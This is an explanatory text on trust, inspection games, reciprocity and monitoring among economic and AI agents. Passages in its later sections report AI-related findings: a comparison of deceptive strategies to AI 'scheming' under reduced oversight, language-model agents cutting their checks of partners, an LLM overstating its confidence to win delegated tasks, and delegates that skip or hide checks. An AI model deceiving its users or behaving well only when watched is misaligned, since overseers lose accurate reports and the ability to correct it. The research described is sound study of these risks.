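The safeguard worked against adversaries, who pushed the ARCTIC agents' scores barely below 25. An agent trained only to reward cooperation scored 9.89 against the same adversary in the prisoner's dilemma. But two ARCTIC agents that both started at 0 hardly cooperated. In the stag hunt they got less than 3% of the possible gain over mutual defection, while ordinary learning agents without the safeguard scored 99.53 with each other. Those ordinary agents scored only 0.13 against the adversary.

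The rule for updating ε explains the stall. An agent with no risk capital defects, and it gains capital only if its partner cooperates. If neither agent has any, both defect and receive exactly the guaranteed amount, so neither gains capital. If both followed the algorithm perfectly, they would defect forever. In a separate set of simulations without neural networks, Roman and colleagues made 5% of actions random, so an agent could cooperate by accident and give its partner some capital. Capital then built up slowly between two ARCTIC agents.

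Starting both agents with a risk capital of 1 raised their share of the possible gain in the stag hunt from 3% to 64%. Against an adversary, this starting capital lowered their score by only a quarter of a point over 100 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that started at 1 obtained only 41% of the possible gain.

The agents in these very simple games knew the guaranteed payoff and what counted as cooperation. Roman and colleagues say that both are harder to establish in larger settings. They also warn that a partner can take an unfair share of the gains without using up an agent's risk capital. For example, a merchant who raised his price to $10.99 would still leave the customer a cent better off than if she hadn't traded, so her risk capital would keep growing.

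### Work that does not divide well

Every step takes money or time, for example to deliver a portion or check it. Suppose each portion of the $10 trade costs the merchant an extra 5 cents to send and the customer an extra 5 cents to pay for. Ten portions then use up half of each side's $1 gain. The merchant also has less reason to stay, because he earns only 5 cents from each later portion. Even when he receives the first payment, he would gain 50 cents by vanishing, whereas without the extra charges he would have gained nothing.

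If the merchant's cost of defection is only 10 cents, the trade needs at least 23 portions even without these charges. At 5 cents per portion, each side would pay $1.15, more than the trade is worth to them. Sandholm reports that escrow companies charged about 5% of the contract price. That is 50 cents in total here, so using one would be cheaper than dividing the trade into ten portions.

Automation can make payments cheaper, but the customer may still have the trouble of deciding whether to make each one. Szabo's *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs* uses this "hassle factor" to explain why very small payments had not succeeded on the internet. A customer who has to think about each of 23 payments may prefer to risk the $10, or not to trade. Software that pays on her behalf could spare her most of those decisions, if it can tell whether each portion is satisfactory.

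Some work is worthless until it is finished. Suppose the merchant is building a machine to the customer's design in ten stages, each of which costs the merchant 90 cents. The finished machine is worth $11 to the customer, but an unfinished one is worth nothing to anybody. If she pays $1 before each stage, her exposure no longer falls back to zero after each stage but grows with every payment, reaching $10 at the last one.

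The merchant can also demand more money from her before the last stage. After nine stages she has paid $9 and has nothing useful, so she would pay up to $11 for the last stage, though they agreed on $1. If every portion is useful on its own, the last one is worth only $1.10 to her, so the merchant can extract at most an extra 10 cents by renegotiating.

Changing the payment dates moves the exposure from one party to the other without removing it. Suppose the buyer has paid *m* dollars, up to $9, when the machine is finished but still in the merchant's workshop. She loses *m* dollars if he disappears, and he loses 9 − *m* dollars if she does, because nobody else wants the machine. Their combined exposure is always $9. An indivisible object that only she wants, such as a portrait of her, presents the same problem.

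Sandholm recommends dividing exchanges into small steps mainly where this is easy, as with information and computing services. In *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design*, Sandholm and Wang examine more generally which exchanges can be made safe, with and without a third party.

### Plans that wait for one another

When several agents share a large job, each may want to choose the order of its own tasks. Their choices can conflict even if they trust one another and every task is useful.

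Suppose an electrician, A, and a plasterer, B, are working on a house. In the kitchen, A must lay cables (*a1*) before B plasters the walls (*b1*). In the hall, B must plaster the ceiling (*b2*) before A hangs the lights (*a2*). Writing ≺ for "must come before", the job requires

*a1* ≺ *b1* and *b2* ≺ *a2*.

Each then makes a plan without consulting the other. A decides to do the hall first, so *a2* ≺ *a1*. B decides to do the kitchen first, so *b1* ≺ *b2*. Together, the four requirements form a cycle:

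*a1* ≺ *b1* ≺ *b2* ≺ *a2* ≺ *a1*.

The electrician waits in the hall for the plasterer to plaster the ceiling, while the plasterer waits in the kitchen for the electrician to lay the cables. Either could end the deadlock by changing rooms, if they found out why the other was waiting. Unlike the farmer who sends grain first, whoever changes rooms risks no payment or goods, though the change may disrupt other appointments.

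*Coordinating Autonomous Planning and Scheduling* (Yadati Narasimha, 2013) describes a larger case with eight transport companies that carry crude oil from a drilling rig to refineries and bring back diesel to run the drills. At one point a truck takes crude oil to a ship and collects diesel from it. If the trucking company plans to move the diesel first and the shipping company plans to move the crude oil first, each waits for the other's cargo.

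The companies have other customers and do not want to reveal their business to a central planner that would order all the tasks. Yadati Narasimha instead adds ordering constraints before the companies plan. These constraints must guarantee that no cycle can arise, whatever each company then decides, so no company has to disclose its plan or revise it later.

For the house, one constraint is enough. If A has to do the kitchen first, the job can finish whichever room B chooses:

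| Electrician's order | Plasterer's order | Result without a constraint | Allowed if A must do the kitchen first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, hall | Kitchen, hall | Job finishes | Yes |
| Kitchen, hall | Hall, kitchen | Job finishes | Yes |
| Hall, kitchen | Hall, kitchen | Job finishes | No |
| Hall, kitchen | Kitchen, hall | Deadlock | No |

The constraint prevents the one harmful combination but also forbids a harmless one. It removes A's choice but not B's, so A has a reason to ask that B be constrained instead, which would work equally well.

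Yadati Narasimha measures autonomy by the choices agents keep. In the oil example, dictating the order to every company would take eight constraints, but five are enough to rule out cycles. The other three companies can still choose whether to carry crude oil or diesel first. If each of the eight companies has two possible orders, there are 256 combinations of plans, and the five constraints leave eight of them.

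Finding the smallest sufficient set of constraints is very hard in general. A set that works for one combination of plans may fail for another, so even checking a proposed set can mean considering a huge number of combinations. Yadati Narasimha cites a proof by Valk that the problem is Σᵖ₂-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. For large jobs, people must often choose between a quick method that restricts agents more than necessary and a search that may take too long. Yadati Narasimha therefore looks for kinds of job for which a computer can find the constraints more efficiently.

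Ruling out cycles does not ensure that the work is done on time. A trucking company and a shipping company may agree on the order of their cargoes but have too few vehicles, or their vehicles may arrive on different days. Coordinating the timetable requires further constraints, which again reduce the companies' freedom. If someone must also inspect each piece before the next agent may start, every inspection adds a delay.

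## How much monitoring is enough, and when does it stop the work?

Inspections take time and money, so a customer may want to check only some of what she buys. The merchant can profit from cheating if she checks too rarely, but checking too often uses up her gain from the trade. Game theorists study this choice in the inspection game, where one party decides whether to cheat and the other whether to inspect.

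### The inspection game

Suppose the customer pays the $10 first, and the merchant can send her a worthless copy of the goods at no cost to himself. She can recognise a copy only by testing it. She gets her $10 back if a test shows that the goods are a copy, but if she doesn't test them, she finds out too late for a refund.

Let *g* be what the merchant gains by cheating unnoticed, compared with trading honestly, and *f* what he loses, on the same comparison, if she catches him. If she tests a share *q* of parcels at random, sending a copy earns him on average

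(1 − *q*)*g* − *qf*

more than honesty does. He has no reason to cheat if this is zero or less, that is, if *q* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *f*).

A copy saves him $9. If she catches him and he only has to give the money back, he ends up with nothing instead of his $1 profit, so *f* is $1 and she must test 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of parcels. If he must also pay an $8 fine, *f* is $9 and she needs to test only half.

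A test costs the customer *c* and saves her a loss *L* if the parcel contains a copy. If a share *x* of parcels are copies, testing is worthwhile when *xL* > *c*, or *x* > *c*/*L*. With a 50-cent test that can save her $10, she should test only if she expects more than 5% of parcels to be copies.

If the merchant were always honest, she would stop testing and he would start sending copies, but if he always sent copies, she would test everything and he would stop. In the only equilibrium, he cheats with probability *c*/*L* and she tests with probability *g*/(*g* + *f*), and neither can do better by changing. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) derives the same result for citizens who may commit crimes and inspectors who may look for them.

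| Fine on top of the refund | Merchant's loss if caught (*f*) | Parcels she tests | Parcels that are copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1 | 90% | 5% |
| $8 | $9 | 50% | 5% |
| $80 | $81 | 10% | 5% |

A larger fine reduces testing but does not change how much cheating occurs. When the fine goes up, cheating is no longer profitable at the old rate of testing, so the merchant stops. The tester then finds nothing, so she tests less, until cheating is profitable again. Her decision depends only on the cost of a test and the loss it prevents, not on the fine. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) offers this as an explanation for why many field studies failed to find less crime where punishment was harsher.

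The same reasoning implies that cheating falls if the customer has more to gain from testing. If she receives the $80 fine herself, a test that exposes a copy is worth $90 to her, and the equilibrium share of copies drops from 5% to about 0.6%. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) calls this the "strategic incentive effect", in which changing one side's incentives changes only the other side's behaviour.

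### When a check costs more than the trade is worth

A customer who tests every parcel keeps $1 minus the cost of a test, so she stops trading if a test costs more than $1. In the random equilibrium, the limit is about 91 cents. She does equally well there whether or not she tests, so her gain equals what she would get without testing. When a test costs 50 cents, that is 0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $10, or 45 cents. In general it is 1 − 1.1*c* dollars, where *c* is the cost of a test in dollars, and it reaches zero when a test costs about 91 cents. Above that price, the merchant would cheat in more than one trade in eleven, which is too often for her to pay first.

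The fine doesn't appear in that formula either, so raising it doesn't benefit the customer. It would if she could commit to a rate of testing. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership, where the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. If the fine is $8 and the customer commits to testing slightly more than half of all parcels, the merchant does best by never sending a copy. The tests cost her about 25 cents per parcel, and she keeps 75 cents instead of 45. With an $80 fine, she needs to test only a tenth of parcels and keeps 95 cents.

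Commitment also lets her use more expensive tests. If testing half the parcels is enough, the trade remains worthwhile until a test costs nearly $2. But she has to keep paying for tests that never find anything, and the merchant has to believe that she will. A public lottery to choose which parcels to test could convince him when a private promise might not.

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) also analyzes a version of the game in which a check exposes cheating only with probability λ. The only equilibrium again includes both cheating and checking, but the customer must now test a share *g*/(λ(*g* + *f*)) of parcels. If the merchant risks only a refund, she needs to expose 90% of copies to deter him, so a test that catches 80% is not enough even if she tests every parcel. With an $8 fine, testing 62.5% of parcels would be enough.

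All these results assume that both sides calculate correctly. Ishikawa and Fontanari also model people who instead imitate others who are doing better. In very large populations, cheating and checking then rise and fall in cycles around the equilibrium. In smaller ones, chance eventually eliminates one behaviour on each side, and imitation cannot bring it back because nobody is left to copy. Cheating is more likely to be the behaviour that disappears when penalties are either large or barely above the gain from cheating, and least likely when they are moderate.

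Penalties lose their effect in this model when inspectors are very rare compared with citizens. The outcome then depends on how common cheating is at the start. If it starts below *c*/*L*, checking isn't worthwhile, the few inspectors all soon stop, and cheating takes over. If it starts above *c*/*L*, cheating dies out. This is some reason to doubt that penalties never matter, but the result assumes that nobody ever reinvents cheating, which is unlikely in a market that new merchants keep entering.

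### Checking less as a partner proves reliable

A customer who buys repeatedly from the same merchant can test the merchant less often as the merchant's record grows. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) measures trust by this reduction in monitoring, because an observer can see it without knowing what an agent believes.

Their agents play a repeated game where each earns 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. The payoffs when only one cooperates vary, so the game can be a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a "snowdrift" game. In the snowdrift game, an agent does best to cooperate if its partner won't, as when one of two drivers must clear a blocked road. An agent can learn whether its partner has cooperated only by checking, which lowers its own payoff, much as a buyer has to spend time finding out whether goods are genuine. The agents have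 five strategies.

| Strategy | What the agent does | When it pays to check |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates whatever happens | Never |
| Always defect | Defects whatever happens | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies its partner's last move | Every round |
| Trust-based cooperation | Plays tit-for-tat until it trusts its partner, then cooperates; goes back to tit-for-tat for good if it finds a defection | Every round at first, then occasionally |
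| Trust-based defection | Cooperates until its partner should trust it, then always defects | Only at first |

A trust-based cooperator starts to trust its partner once the cooperative moves it has seen outnumber the defections by a set threshold. In the main simulations, the threshold is 3, an agent that trusts its partner checks with a probability of 25% each round, and the game lasts 50 rounds. If each check costs 0.25, two tit-for-tat players, who check every round, each spend 12.5 on checks, a quarter of what they earn by cooperating. Two trust-based cooperators each spend 0.75 over the first three rounds and about 2.9 over the other 47, less than 4 in total.

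Trust-based defectors exploit this saving. They can defect for four rounds on average before a check exposes them, earning at most 2 per round, so they make about 10 at best over the whole game, compared with about 46 for each of two trust-based cooperators. The betrayed partner can lose up to 4 during the deception. It then loses almost 11 to checks over the remaining rounds, because it returns to tit-for-tat and keeps checking a partner that never cooperates again. An agent free to leave would avoid that larger loss.

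Checking even less can make betrayal attractive. If a trusting agent checks with only 4% probability, the payoff it loses to checks falls to about 1.2, but a deceiver can defect for about 21 rounds on average and gain up to 45. This helps explain why, when Perret and colleagues lowered the probability from 25% to 4%, cooperation fell in the prisoner's dilemma but rose in the stag hunt and the snowdrift game, where defecting against a cooperator is less rewarding.

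Perret and colleagues let the five strategies compete in a population of 100 agents that tended to copy whoever was earning more. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy at intermediate checking costs, while defection was the most common at high costs. Adding the two trust-based strategies still raised cooperation at every cost studied.

In the stag hunt without errors, the trusting strategy was common but made little difference to cooperation. Tit-for-tat players helped cooperation get started, and agents that always cooperated then did well without spending resources on checks. Reducing the resources needed for monitoring would therefore probably help more where partners are tempted to cheat than where they only need assurance that others will cooperate.

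The case for trust is stronger when agents sometimes defect by accident. One accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players sets off retaliation, whereas a trust-based cooperator that checks a quarter of the time overlooks three in four. In the stag hunt, trust-based strategies raised cooperation once errors were possible, and in the prisoner's dilemma they helped most when agents erred 2–3% of the time. More errors also meant more defectors, but error rates of up to 10% did not cancel the benefit.

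Two simplifications limit these results. Perret and colleagues fixed the threshold and the later rate of checking instead of letting them evolve, and their agents never regained trust after losing it. Letting agents rebuild trust could save more partnerships but would give deceivers a second chance. Perret and colleagues compare trust-based defection to "scheming", in which an AI system behaves well during training and pursues other goals once its developers watch it less closely.

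### Six language models in an escape room

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, used the same idea to test whether language-model agents check a partner less once it has proved reliable. Four agents must escape a room by entering a password made of the answers to four arithmetic puzzles. Each agent knows the answer to one puzzle. It sees only which agents have endorsed an answer to each of the other three puzzles, not the answer itself.

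Each agent starts with four coins. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one coin to see and solve another puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password lets all surviving agents escape, but a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape score their remaining coins, and the others score nothing.

Copies of one language model play agents A, B and C. Agent D follows a script, so Chen can decide when it gives a wrong answer. The others can only infer D's error, either when another agent endorses a different answer to D's puzzle or when a volunteer dies.

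Some models check more than others, regardless of their partners. Chen therefore compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasoned normally during a game but remembered nothing from earlier games. If a model with memory checks less than this baseline when D is always right, Chen counts the difference as trust. The last column of the table covers all the conditions in which D sometimes failed.

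| Model | Checks per game without memory | With memory, D always right | Change | With memory, after D failed in the first game | Deaths because nobody volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 | 83% |
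| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 | 99% |

Four models reduced their checking by roughly 60–85% when D was reliable. GPT-5.4 mini's drop was smaller and may not be statistically significant, since Chen reports it as significant in the main table but as not significant in the appendix. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how often it checked, and still made almost six checks per game with a partner that had never been wrong.

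When D failed once, in the first game, most of the models checked more for the rest of the run. Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking as often as it did without memory, while Opus and GPT-5.1 went about halfway back or less. Sonnet checked no more than it did when D had never failed. But when D failed twice after three good games, Sonnet's checks rose from 2.20 to 2.87 per game and Opus's from 1.33 to 2.51.

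The models also differed in whom they checked. After the early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D's puzzle, compared with 7% in the memoryless version, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 3% to 28%. For Opus and Sonnet it stayed at about a quarter, so they checked agents that had never made a mistake just as much. When an agent spreads its checks this way, one unreliable partner burdens the whole team with extra monitoring.

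Agents aimed more of their checks at a partner after two failures close together than after two far apart. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D, compared with 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks was nearly the same either way, so the timing changed how the agents divided their checks among partners. Chen suggests that the agents carry forward a brief account of each partner, in which two failures in a row become "D is unreliable". An agent that only counted failures would react the same way to both patterns.

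Excessive checking did serious harm in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score in every condition, and its agents survived only 44% of the time when D sometimes failed, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1, which had the highest. Nobody had volunteered in 99% of the cases where a Flash agent died. The same cause accounted for 68–83% of deaths among the other models' agents, so Flash's low survival rate is stronger evidence of a problem than the 99% alone.

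Much of this follows from the rules. Suppose all four agents are alive and one of them expects nobody else to volunteer. If it waits a round to make another check, it has a one-in-four chance of dying. So it should volunteer as soon as it is more than 75% sure of the password, even if the extra check would make it certain. A customer who pays first in the $10 trade needs to be 91% sure, and she loses nothing by waiting. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy. That holds where delay is dangerous, but the argument would be weaker for a task that can wait and whose mistakes are permanent.

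A volunteer also takes all the risk for a reward that everyone shares, so each agent has a reason to let another go first. Some of the deaths may come from this incentive to wait rather than from a failure to trust D. High scores did not always require a large drop in checking. GPT-5.4 mini scored 3.44 coins per game with a reliable D, more than Opus (3.39) or Sonnet (3.08), because it had checked little from the start.

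The samples are small, with five runs per model when D is reliable and ten for each pattern of failures. The puzzles are easy, and D follows a fixed script regardless of how the others treat it. Chen limits the findings to the six releases tested, and their three developers have since brought out newer models.

### What good behaviour under observation proves

Announcing checks in advance may limit what a customer learns from them. Suppose some merchants send genuine goods only when they know she will test them. If she announces every test, these merchants pass as often as honest ones, so passing results don't help her tell the two apart. She would learn more from a single surprise test, because a dishonest merchant who thought he was unobserved would send a counterfeit. If she always announces her tests, she therefore never gets a good reason to stop testing.

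In Strickland's *Surveillance and Trust* (1958), participants played a supervisor who had monitored one of two fictitious subordinates more than the other, though both did similar work. *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018) reports that participants trusted the less monitored subordinate more. They apparently discounted the other's good conduct because he had been watched.

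Schweitzer and colleagues found the opposite mistake in four studies with real money. In the first study, 182 people played in pairs. One player in each pair received five points per round and could pass some to the other, who got four times the amount and decided how much to return. In monitored rounds, the first player saw how much the second had returned. In the other rounds, the first player learned this only at the end of the experiment.

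When the second players knew in advance which rounds were monitored, they returned money in those rounds and took advantage of their partners in the rest. The first players, not expecting this, saw good behaviour in monitored rounds as a sign of character and kept passing money in rounds where they could not see the result.

Strickland's participants compared two people side by side, which may have drawn their attention to the difference in monitoring, whereas players in the later studies saw only one partner. People may discount monitored behaviour only when something reminds them to. Either way, checks that the partner cannot predict give better evidence than announced ones.

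### Does control make people do less?

Supervision may also make a partner less willing to cooperate. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a game in which an agent could transfer part of an endowment to a principal, who received twice the amount. Before the agent decided, the principal could impose a minimum transfer. Most agents gave less when the principal imposed one, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

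Whether control helps the principal depends on the size of this reaction. Suppose 80% of agents would freely transfer 30 units and the rest would transfer nothing. A minimum of 10 raises the average transfer by 2 units if the willing agents don't react. If they cut their transfers by more than 2.5 units each, the principal would do better without the minimum.

Later experiments found weaker reactions. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) repeated one version of the game in *The Hidden Costs of Control: An Unsuccessful Replication Study*. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, ran three repetitions with 364 subjects. Their results largely conflicted with the original, and the hidden costs were mostly small. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) still described the evidence from laboratories in different countries as mixed.

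Some people seem to resent control, but the experiments don't reliably show how much it reduces cooperation. They also tested a compulsory minimum, which restricts what an agent may do. A merchant may resent a customer testing a parcel less, because the test doesn't restrict what the merchant may do.

### Monitoring a subcontractor

Monitoring is harder when the partner subcontracts some of the work. Suppose agent A hires B, and B hires C to do part of the job. A has no contract with C and may not be able to see C's work, and B may not want A to know who C is. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a way for people and AI agents to handle such chains.

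In this scheme, B checks C's work and sends A a cryptographically signed report on it, along with B's own work. A then checks B's work and confirms that B properly checked C's. An independent party certifies B's checking methods so that A has a reason to rely on the reports. Responsibility follows the contracts, so if C's mistake harms A, A claims against B, and B claims against C.

A signature proves who wrote a report but not that it is true. B is liable for C's failures, so it may prefer not to look for them or not to report them. A must therefore monitor B's checks, which is another inspection game. Suppose B saves 50 cents when it skips a check undetected and has a net loss of $4.50 when A catches it. A then has to audit 0.50/(0.50 + 4.50), or 10%, of B's checks, if an audit reveals whether B really did the work.

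As in the farmer's cycle, the risk grows with each extra agent. If each report in a chain of five has an independent 95% chance of being accurate, the chance that all five are accurate is only 77%. Liability protects A only up to the amount B can pay.

Agents may misreport even about their own work. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that tells a user how confident it is about a task before she decides whether to give it the task. The agent receives a fee for every task she gives it, successful or not, and she learns how well it performs only on those tasks. The paper proves that completely honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium in its two-round model. If the user believed every report, she would treat a failure as an honest mistake, so the agent could safely exaggerate.

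Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and gave it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculate that such reporting would eliminate 68% of the gains from delegation. Most of that loss would remain even if the user knew how the agent behaved, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed.

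A therefore does better to check results directly where it can. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", under which an agent delegates a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent splits the task into smaller ones until each has a suitable test. For example, the agent might split a request for a program into requests for separate functions, each of which must pass automated tests.

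Splitting does not help with every task. Tomašev and colleagues give designing a compelling logo as an example of highly subjective work, where a person has to say what counts as success. Without that person, an agent that followed the rule strictly would never delegate the task. Functions that pass their own tests may also fail when run together, so the finished program needs its own test. A harmful project can look innocent in pieces, so the agents doing each piece may find it harder to recognise and refuse.

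Each additional piece also needs its own specification, agreement and check. Tomašev and colleagues accept that this overhead can exceed the value of short, simple tasks, and recommend doing those tasks without the full procedure.

When a chain of agents is long, the person who gave the original instruction cannot realistically inspect every subcontractor. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything done further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. Stopping limits the harm if something has gone wrong, but the work must wait for an answer.

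One person may receive such requests from many agents. Suppose a reviewer can decide ten requests an hour. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and review times, a request takes 1/(10 − *a*) hours on average from arrival to decision, where *a* is the number arriving per hour. The average is 30 minutes at eight requests an hour and two hours at nine and a half. At twelve, the backlog grows by about two requests every hour.

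The reviewer may respond by approving requests without reading them. Tomašev and colleagues warn of this "alarm fatigue" and suggest asking for human attention mainly when a task is critical or uncertain. They also say that an agent can reassign the task after a failure it can undo, but should stop or call a person after one that is irreversible and critical. If only a third of the twelve hourly requests concern actions that nobody can undo, and the agents handle the rest themselves, the reviewer receives four an hour and the average time to a decision falls to ten minutes. Tomašev and colleagues propose these measures but do not report any tests of them.

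## When does reciprocity sustain cooperation, and when does it lock into retaliation?

In direct reciprocity, an agent treats a partner as that partner has treated it. For example, once a customer knows whether a merchant did his part, she can cooperate or refuse to cooperate with him next time. In indirect reciprocity, an agent treats a partner as that partner has treated others. In both cases the penalty for defecting is lost cooperation, so the agents need no court or fine. But a partner may answer one punishment with another, and two agents that both want to trade can go on punishing each other.

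### How long must the relationship last?

In the version of the $10 trade where both sides act at the same time, they see the result of each trade and meet for another with continuation probability *c*. Each side cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good, a rule game theorists call grim trigger.

If the customer always pays, she expects to gain

1 + *c* + *c*² + … = 1/(1 − *c*) dollars.

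If she keeps her money, she gets goods worth $11 for nothing and never gains from the merchant again. Paying is at least as good if

1/(1 − *c*) ≥ 11, that is, if *c* ≥ 10/11.

The merchant can gain $10 by keeping the goods once, so for him *c* must be at least 9/10.

These numbers equal the reliability *p* that each trader required before going first in a single trade. The customer needed odds of at least 10 to 1 in that trade. In the repeated trade, she gives up a $10 saving today to gain $1 on each later trade. She expects *c*/(1 − *c*) later trades, so *c*/(1 − *c*) must also be at least 10.

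The thresholds coincide because paying costs her $10 whether or not the merchant ships. In general, let *R* be the payoff when both cooperate, *P* when both defect, *T* for defecting against a cooperator and *S* for cooperating with a defector. Grim trigger requires *c* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), while going first in a single trade requires *p* ≥ (*P* − *S*)/(*R* − *S*). The two thresholds are equal when *R* + *P* = *T* + *S*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls games that meet this condition exchange games. Many researchers instead use payoffs of *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0, which require *c* to be at least 1/2 and *p* at least 1/3.

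Cooperation breaks down by backward induction if the players know which trade will be the last, or know an upper limit on the number of trades. It can still last until near the end if each player thinks the other might be a genuine reciprocator, as the economist David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982.

Even when *c* is high enough, the traders may not cooperate, because defecting forever is also an equilibrium. Under grim trigger, a single accidental defection also ends cooperation permanently. If each trader has a 1% chance of defecting by accident in any trade, cooperation lasts about 50 trades on average.

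### Tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is milder. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament. Each program played all the others, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat scored highest, and it also won a second tournament, whose 63 entrants all knew the results of the first.

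Axelrod gave four reasons for the success of tit for tat. It is never the first to defect, it retaliates at once, it resumes cooperation as soon as its partner does, and its partner can easily work out what it will do. In the first tournament, the top eight places went to the eight programs that were never the first to defect.

In the $10 trade, tit-for-tat needs the same continuation probability, *c*, as grim trigger. A customer who skips one payment saves $10. If there is another trade, she pays but the merchant retaliates by withholding goods worth $11. She therefore does better to keep paying if 11*c* > 10.

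Later results have weakened the case for tit-for-tat. In 2004 and 2005, researchers held new tournaments for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book. In the one closest to his original, tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty. No rule is best against every set of partners, and in Axelrod's tournaments no player ever made a move by mistake.

### Two ways to get stuck

Suppose the customer follows tit-for-tat, except that she keeps her money in the first trade because another merchant once cheated her. If this merchant is just as wary, both defect in the first trade and then copy each other's defection in every later one. Each would cooperate if the other did so first, so they are deadlocked. The learning agents that started with no risk capital deadlocked in the same way.

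Starting with cooperation avoids this deadlock, but one mistake can still set off repeated retaliation. In the next example, both traders play tit-for-tat, but in the second trade the merchant mislays the order and fails to ship.

| Trade | Customer | Merchant | Customer's gain | Merchant's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays | Ships | +$1 | +$1 |
| 2 | Pays | Fails to ship by mistake | −$10 | +$10 |
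| 3 | Keeps her money | Ships | +$11 | −$9 |
| 4 | Pays | Keeps the goods | −$10 | +$10 |
| 5 | Keeps her money | Ships | +$11 | −$9 |

The customer and the merchant take turns punishing each other for the last punishment. They average 50 cents per trade instead of $1, and only another mistake can change the pattern. In trade 6, the pattern calls for the customer to pay and the merchant to keep the goods. If he ships by mistake, they both go on cooperating, but if she keeps her money by mistake, they both go on defecting.

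This is enough to work out how they fare over a very long series. Let *e* be the small chance that a trader does the opposite of what he or she intended. Mutual cooperation ends when either trader errs, so its chance of ending in any trade is about 2*e*, and mutual defection ends at the same rate. Alternating retaliation turns into mutual cooperation with probability *e* and into mutual defection with probability *e*. For the shares of time to be steady, as many trades must leave each pattern as enter it:

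2*e* × (share of mutual cooperation) = *e* × (share of retaliation),

and likewise for mutual defection. So the traders spend a quarter of their trades in mutual cooperation, half in retaliation and a quarter in mutual defection. On average they earn as much as two players who choose at random.

The error rate *e* doesn't affect the long-run shares of cooperation and retaliation, because making mistakes rarer lengthens the spells of both by the same factor. Rarer mistakes do help in shorter relationships. If two traders each err 1% of the time, they have about a two-in-three chance of completing twenty trades without a mistake.

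### How much forgiveness is safe?

Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after a defection. Let *f* be the probability that it does so. In a long relationship, a partner who defects once gains *T* − *R* and then loses *R* − *S* in the next round, unless the forgiving player lets it pass. To deter a single defection,

(1 − *f*)(*R* − *S*) ≥ *T* − *R*.

A partner who always defects receives *T* whenever the player forgives and *P* otherwise. To make this no better than cooperating,

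*fT* + (1 − *f*)*P* ≤ *R*.

The highest safe rate is therefore the smaller of 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*), a formula that Per Molander published in 1985. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two expressions are 1/3 and 1/2, so a player can forgive one defection in three. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 25% for these payoffs, but its own formula yields 1/3.)

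Forgiveness must be much rarer in the $10 trade. The customer can forgive at most one failure in ten, and the merchant one in eleven. The same limits apply to how often the grounded programs could cooperate outright without making it profitable to cheat, because in both cases a defector gains when the other side cooperates anyway. The limits on forgiveness are lower still if the relationship may end soon. At a continuation probability of 95%, the customer can forgive only one failure in nineteen, and at 90% none.

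When two traders each make mistakes 1% of the time, they both cooperate in about 83% of their trades if each forgives one failure in eleven, compared with 25% if neither forgives. But a merchant who never ships takes an average of 91 cents per trade from a customer who forgives this often, for as long as she keeps trading with him.

Another repair is for the agent that made the mistake to accept its punishment. The economist Robert Sugden analysed players who know when they have defected by mistake, though their partners do not, and who atone by cooperating afterwards, a rule other researchers call contrite tit-for-tat. In the example, the merchant would ship in trade 4 instead of retaliating, and the customer, who saw him ship in trade 3, would pay. Cooperation would resume after one punishment, and the mistake would cost each of them $1.

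Contrition gives a cheat no extra opportunity to exploit the agent, because the agent is lenient only after its own mistakes. It fails when neither side knows who erred. Suppose the merchant ships the goods and a neighbour takes in the parcel without telling the customer. When she retaliates, she thinks she is punishing him for cheating, but he thinks she has cheated him, and the alternating retaliation begins.

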